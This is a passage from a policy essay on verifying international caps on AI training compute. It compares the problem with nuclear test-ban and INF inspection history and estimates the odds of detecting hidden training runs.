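Detecting a training run after it has finished would still show who broke the agreement, and could justify sanctions or closer inspections, but the cheater would already have the model. Nuclear test bans have no comparable deadline. Seismologists detect a test only after the explosion, but the explosion destroys the device, and a state usually needs more time to turn what it has learned into a reliable arsenal. Other governments can use that time to respond.

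Chips that stop automatically would help with the deadline. Ansari describes a design in which each chip has a computing allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. The controls would consist of about 10,000 small blocks spread across the chip and would add less than 1% to the area of an H100.

If licences lasted a week, 100,000 H100s could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after inspectors refused renewal. Inspectors could therefore keep a run under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP if they raised the alarm before it reached about three quarters of that total. A million chips could pass the cap in three days, so their licences would need to last only hours, or a day or two at most.

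Ansari finds that this technology still needs research and has no working prototypes. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an operator with access to the chip's internal software might be able to alter them. Short licences would also be politically difficult, since whoever issued them could shut down another country's AI services within days. Each side would probably insist on a say in issuing its own licences, which would weaken the control.

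### How much a hidden copy is worth

A copy of the weights is most valuable to someone with enough chips to run it widely. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits in the combined memory of 16 H100s, which is exactly the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight. At 20% utilisation, 16 H100s could produce:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 1,600 tokens per second

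If one AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, 16 H100s can run 32 agents, and a million agents would need 500,000 H100s. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If that fraction were 5%, the same 16 chips could run up to 640 agents, memory permitting, and a million agents would need 25,000 H100s.

A chip ceiling would therefore still restrict a party with a prohibited model. It could stop that party from automating much of an economy or running huge numbers of AI researchers, if the ceiling were low enough and inspectors could see how the party used its remaining chips. It would do much less against a few dozen agents planning a cyberattack or advising on a biological weapon. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so ten million tokens would cost under $50.

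A stolen or hidden model also loses some of its advantage as others build better ones and as rising algorithmic efficiency lets more developers reproduce what it does. This is much less reassuring under a treaty that stops developers from training better models, because a hidden model could then remain among the best in the world for many years. An old model also remains as capable as ever, although defences against it may improve.

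### Replaying a run from its checkpoints

The persistence of weights also helps inspectors. During a long run, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that let them restart after a fault. Shavit's method of rerunning sampled segments, described earlier as a routine check on declared work, relies on these checkpoints. They could also help settle a dispute years later.

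An inspector could repeat any stretch of a training run between two checkpoints, whereas nuclear monitors cannot repeat an explosion. Even the scientists who set one off see it only partly, because it destroys any instruments placed close by. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several different computer models could explain the same test data. Outside observers know even less, as in the dispute over the alleged Chinese test of 2020.

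Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a rival government suspects it actually used twice that. Inspectors could check that each saved stage of training led to the next, and that the last one matched the model in use. A developer that had secretly trained the model for longer would have to fake a training history that still led to the same weights.

Storing the evidence costs little compared with the run. Besides the weights, a full checkpoint includes data the training program needs to continue, so it might take up 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A hundred checkpoints would fit on about 60 large hard drives. Replaying the run costs more. If the hundred checkpoints divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP evenly, each segment would take 10²⁴ FLOP to repeat, or about nine days on 3,200 H100s. More frequent checkpoints would shorten each replay but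 take more storage.

Every late checkpoint is a nearly finished model, so an archive kept for inspectors would be an attractive target for thieves and would need at least as much protection as the final weights. A treaty that required the parties to destroy a prohibited model would have to let inspectors examine the checkpoints first.

Checkpoints are most useful for letting an honest party clear itself, since a party that carried out a secret run would not hand them over. A country accused of a secret nuclear test may have no way to clear itself. An agreement could require parties to keep checkpoints for every run above the reporting threshold and treat missing ones as a violation, so that a party could not answer a well-founded suspicion by saying it had kept no records.

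## Deciding how much undetected cheating an agreement can bear

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree how many times a year each could send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could estimate how many earthquakes might pass for explosions, but neither number came from them, as Daley points out. Each government had to decide how much risk of a missed test it would accept. The parties to an AI agreement would have to make the same decision, because no way of monitoring chips or data centres would catch every violation.

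Kennedy wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had previously insisted on 12 to 20 inspections but had since lowered its request to eight to ten. Khrushchev replied that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he was offering two or three solely to reach an agreement. Soviet officials also believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already suggested two to four, but Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. The conversations were informal and had no interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

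The Americans did try to work out what they needed. CIA director John McCone's notes from a White House meeting that February survive in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). Officials expected about 60 suspicious events a year, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would give a high enough chance of ruling out a significant test. When Kennedy asked how big a test the Soviet Union could carry out, the answers ranged from 10 to 30 kilotons.

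By a rough calculation, the four disputed inspections would have nearly doubled the chance of reaching a secret test. Suppose six of the 60 events were secret tests and inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Three visits would have had a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits a 54% chance. Inspectors would probably have chosen better than at random, because some tremors look more like explosions than others, but a visit could also have failed to find proof. The calculation doesn't show whether a 54% chance is enough.

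Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying, and in July he withdrew even those, which ended hopes of a complete ban.

One idea from the failed talks may suit AI better than it suited the Cold War. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan raised the possibility of a quota of visits covering several years. With 35 visits over five years instead of seven every year, a government could use 15 in a year when it had good reason for suspicion, and a cheater couldn't simply wait until that year's visits had run out.

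### Catching a violation before it matters

By the 1980s American officials called the standard they wanted "effective verification". The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, which is testimony on the INF Treaty, explains that the United States wanted to be sure the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way or, if it had, to "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". This ability would also discourage cheating.

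The standard tolerates small violations. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reports that Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, told senators that no system could rule out missiles hidden in Soviet territory. But he argued that a secret force big enough to matter would be expensive and risky to keep, and would become less reliable over time because the Soviet Union could not flight-test the missiles. The two dozen undeclared SS-23s in East Germany fit his argument fairly well, since they were too few to change the military balance.

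People disagree about which violations are significant, however. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one deep inland near Krasnoyarsk, which was a clear violation but arguably made little military difference. But the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and gave missile-tracking radars as one of its main examples.

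An AI agreement could use the same standard if its drafters set the legal limit well below the violation they feared most. Suppose they prohibited runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but believed that serious danger began at 10²⁶. They could design the monitoring to be almost certain to catch a 10²⁶ run, which needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and accept a lower chance of catching a run near the limit, which needs about 320. MIRI's low threshold already leaves such a margin. But nobody knows where serious danger begins, and efficiency gains of sixfold a year would use up a hundredfold margin in about two and a half years.

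The requirement to respond in time is harder to meet. For AI, the response has to come before the cheater has useful weights, since inspectors cannot reliably remove them afterwards. Nitze's point about reliability doesn't help either, because the owner of a hidden model can test it in secret on a few chips, and it will work as well in ten years as on the day it was finished.

Timely detection also does little good if a government then hesitates to respond. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that, to protect an agreement, Washington typically avoids confronting violators and keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. The five years of talks over Russia's banned missile give this claim some support.

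### Several tests and one training run

McCone's notes from 1963 summarise the reasoning behind the American position. The Soviet Union would need a series of secret tests to learn anything important, and the monitoring system would detect a series. The chance of catching at least one violation rises with each test, as it does with each random segment of declared work that inspectors rerun. If each test has a 30% chance of being detected, six tests give an 88% chance of catching at least one. Fairly poor instruments can therefore protect well against a long programme. McCone was not convinced. He thought the Soviet Union could escape detection by planning carefully and spreading the tests over several locations, and that it would gain useful knowledge from them.

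Weapon designers have not always needed a series of tests. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa built six bombs without a nuclear test. But countries that wanted compact warheads for missiles generally tested many times.

A prohibited AI model might need only one large training run. If monitors have a 30% chance of catching that run, their overall chance of catching the cheater is also 30%, and once the run finishes, the cheater has the model it wanted. This is a less serious weakness in the comparison with test bans than it looks, because a training run lasts for weeks, unlike an explosion. Developers also normally carry out smaller experiments before they commit so much hardware, and a run needs staff, any of whom might reveal it.

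Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose monitors have a 5% chance of noticing a hidden run in any given week. Over a 13-week run, their chance of noticing it is 49%. If it takes four weeks to stop the run after an alarm, they must notice it in the first nine weeks, and the chance falls to 37%. Suppose the developer also carries out four rehearsal runs, each with a 10% chance of detection, and employs 50 people, each with a 1% chance of reporting the project in time. The combined chance of detection in time rises to 75%.

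A small run offers fewer opportunities for detection. Five trusted people might be able to manage 320 chips, and the rehearsals might be legal because they fall below the reporting threshold. With the same weekly odds of detection, the chance of catching the project in time is only about 40%. So the contrast with nuclear testing is misleading for the largest runs, which resemble a long programme, but mostly correct for the small ones that the strictest proposals would prohibit.

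All these sums assume that detections are independent, but often one failure to detect makes the next more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that monitors can see a secret test site and detect every test there, and a 70% chance that they can't see it at all. The chance of detecting any tests is then 30%, whether there is one test or six. A cavity that muffles the first explosion will probably muffle the rest, and a data centre that looks like a warehouse in the first week still looks like one in the thirteenth. The employees are not independent either, because the same security service watches them all. A drafter should therefore put more weight on combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as chip records and whistleblowers, than on repeating one method more often.

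False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a weekly check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a data centre that complies with the agreement has a 41% chance of at least one in a year. A country with 100 such sites would have about 52 false alarms a year, nearly as many as the 60 suspicious tremors that worried American officials in 1963. Someone would need access to investigate each of them.

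### Access that reassures also exposes

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their forces, even though two rivals who both build up often spend a great deal of money and end up about where they started. They argue that monitoring has to make a country's weapons visible enough to show that it is complying, but not so visible that its security suffers, and that sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions.

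Iraq is an example of the danger. United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons through most of the 1990s. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed buildings belonging to Saddam Hussein's security services, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. A government that remembers this has a reason to refuse inspectors even if it has no banned weapons.

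The problem is more severe for some technologies than for others. Daley describes a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist. Missile silos are large and fixed, and an outsider can recognise them fairly easily. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the plant and may learn valuable commercial secrets there. Frontier AI falls somewhere between the two, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing.

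For AI, how much access inspectors need also depends on the cap. A government may need little more than a reliable list of large data centres to look for a run on 320,000 H100s, but inspectors would need readings from individual racks and records of the work done there to find 320 chips inside a fleet of 100,000. Choosing a low cap for safety therefore means asking the other side to reveal much more.

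Countries often avoid deciding how much undetected cheating to accept by having no monitoring. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, which Uppsala University (2026) calls a fragile political choice. Without oversight, a country can break an agreement in secret, as the Soviet Union did by running a biological weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Daley's feedback loop

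*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the conflict between transparency and security and the burden of showing that something did not happen as separate challenges. Daley's main contribution is to argue that such problems affect one another, so improving one part of AI verification can make another worse.

His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Such runs would still be legal if the parties declared them and allowed monitoring. AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a jointly run technical body would compare reports based on these records with the known stock of chips. This agreement is much weaker than a cap because it gives warning of large runs but doesn't prevent them.

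The agreement could still run into trouble. Suppose China puts less detail in its reports because it worries they will reveal how often its laboratories run experiments or how reliable its data centres are. American analysts can then no longer rule out an undeclared training run. Opponents of the agreement in Washington cite the missing detail and demand inspections. These would expose more than the original reports did, so China becomes even more reluctant to share information.

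Better technology can speed up this loop. An AI system that finds hidden training runs in power data may also work out a rival's development schedule from the same data. The inspected country also has to consider future systems, because the other side can store what it collects and analyse it again later. A stronger monitoring tool may therefore leave the two governments further from agreement.

Daley takes the political part of the argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Muffling an explosion in a cavity was a real technique, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete test ban used the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be and what would happen to a country caught trying it. Daley expects similar disputes over what size of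 undeclared AI run monitors must find, and how quickly.

The loop is plausible, but Daley argues for it from incentives and does not measure how strong it is. The history he starts from only partly fits. Between 1962 and 1963 the American demand for inspections fell by more than half, so lingering doubt did not lead to ever larger demands. Talks still failed because the Soviet Union then refused any inspections. In 1987 the same two countries accepted far more intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty, so the loop can be broken when leaders want an agreement enough.

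Daley calls his first remedy filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the fact that matters, such as whether a run exceeded the threshold, from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected and passed on. Kennedy tried a simple version in 1962, when he offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, but this did not persuade Khrushchev. Modern cryptography might do better, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown it would work against a determined state, and that some information will always leak.

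He also wants experts from both sides to test possible evasions together, with agreed assumptions and published margins of error, before negotiators commit to positions. This would make it harder to present every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement cannot work.

### Planning for less than the worst case

Panda and McKeon apply lessons from nuclear practice to the same problem. Their first principle is to avoid designing verification around the worst case. They recognise that governments find this difficult, because the worse a possible outcome is, the harder it is to leave out of planning. American strategists never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. In AI, the corresponding fears are of a superintelligence beyond human control and of a rival crossing an important threshold first. But a monitoring system that has to rule out every possible violation would require access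 that no government is likely to grant.

They also stress definitions and procedures, which they call "really annoying (and critical)". For AI, two obvious things to settle are the number format for measuring chips and the treatment of generated training data. Even a plain number can cause months of trouble if two governments remember it differently, as happened with Dean's offer.

Panda and McKeon want technical work to start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between experts on verification. The Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban. Daley considers the group an imperfect model because AI is developing too quickly for such a long process, and prefers short rounds of testing that begin unofficially.

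Countries without leading AI companies could do some of this work. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia is suited to it because it has no frontier laboratory to protect and could make little use of a rival's secrets. It also has 160 data centres where researchers could test power monitoring under real conditions. Australia is an American ally, so China would probably not treat it as neutral, but it could contribute to a larger international body. Using inspectors from such countries might ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, at least for commercial secrets, provided the inspectors' findings did not reach Washington or Beijing.

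### If one missed run could be decisive

The strongest reason to reject this advice is the belief that a single undetected run could settle the competition. Some simple arithmetic shows how this belief changes the standard. Suppose that a government caught cheating loses its model and pays a penalty, and that it cheats only if it expects to come out ahead. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of being stopped > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

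The table shows the result for three sizes of gain. The last column gives the weekly chance of detection that monitors would need to reach that level within four weeks, assuming that each week is independent and that an alarm leads to a successful response.

| Gain from cheating, compared with the penalty | Chance of being stopped that deters cheating | Chance of detection needed each week |
|---|---|---|
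| Equal | 50% | 16% |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 44% |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 68% |

An agreement can tolerate quite a lot of undetected cheating if the cheater gains only a somewhat better model. But if the gain is permanent dominance, no realistic penalty would outweigh it, so monitoring has to be almost perfect. Nuclear safeguards never had to meet that standard. Baker notes that whenever early inspections missed a secret facility, the country either gave up its weapons programme or was found out before it had built a bomb.

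Applying Panda and McKeon's advice to a run cap means assuming that a model trained somewhat above the cap would be only somewhat more capable, and that other countries would have time to respond. The record so far mostly supports this. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. But DeepSeek was free to train whatever it liked. Under an agreement, honest parties would be holding back while the cheater moved ahead, and they might not know they were behind.

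The opposing view requires both that superintelligence would be decisive and that the dangerous training run would be small enough to hide. Weak monitoring of small runs is acceptable to someone who thinks the dangerous run would take 10²⁷ FLOP, but not to someone who thinks 10²⁴ might be enough. Two people who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about verification because they estimate the required computation differently. As training becomes more efficient, both will tend to move towards the stricter standard.

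The belief that a lead would be decisive also affects which countries would sign. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting monopoly has little reason to give its rivals warning, though a country that is behind would welcome the warning. His proposed agreement makes sense only if neither government is confident that its lead would last.

A government that believed nobody could control the resulting system would gain nothing from a secret training run, so it would need little deterring. The danger would come from a government that thought its own engineers could manage the risk. Convincing it otherwise might do as much to prevent cheating as better monitoring, and would not require access to anyone's data centres.
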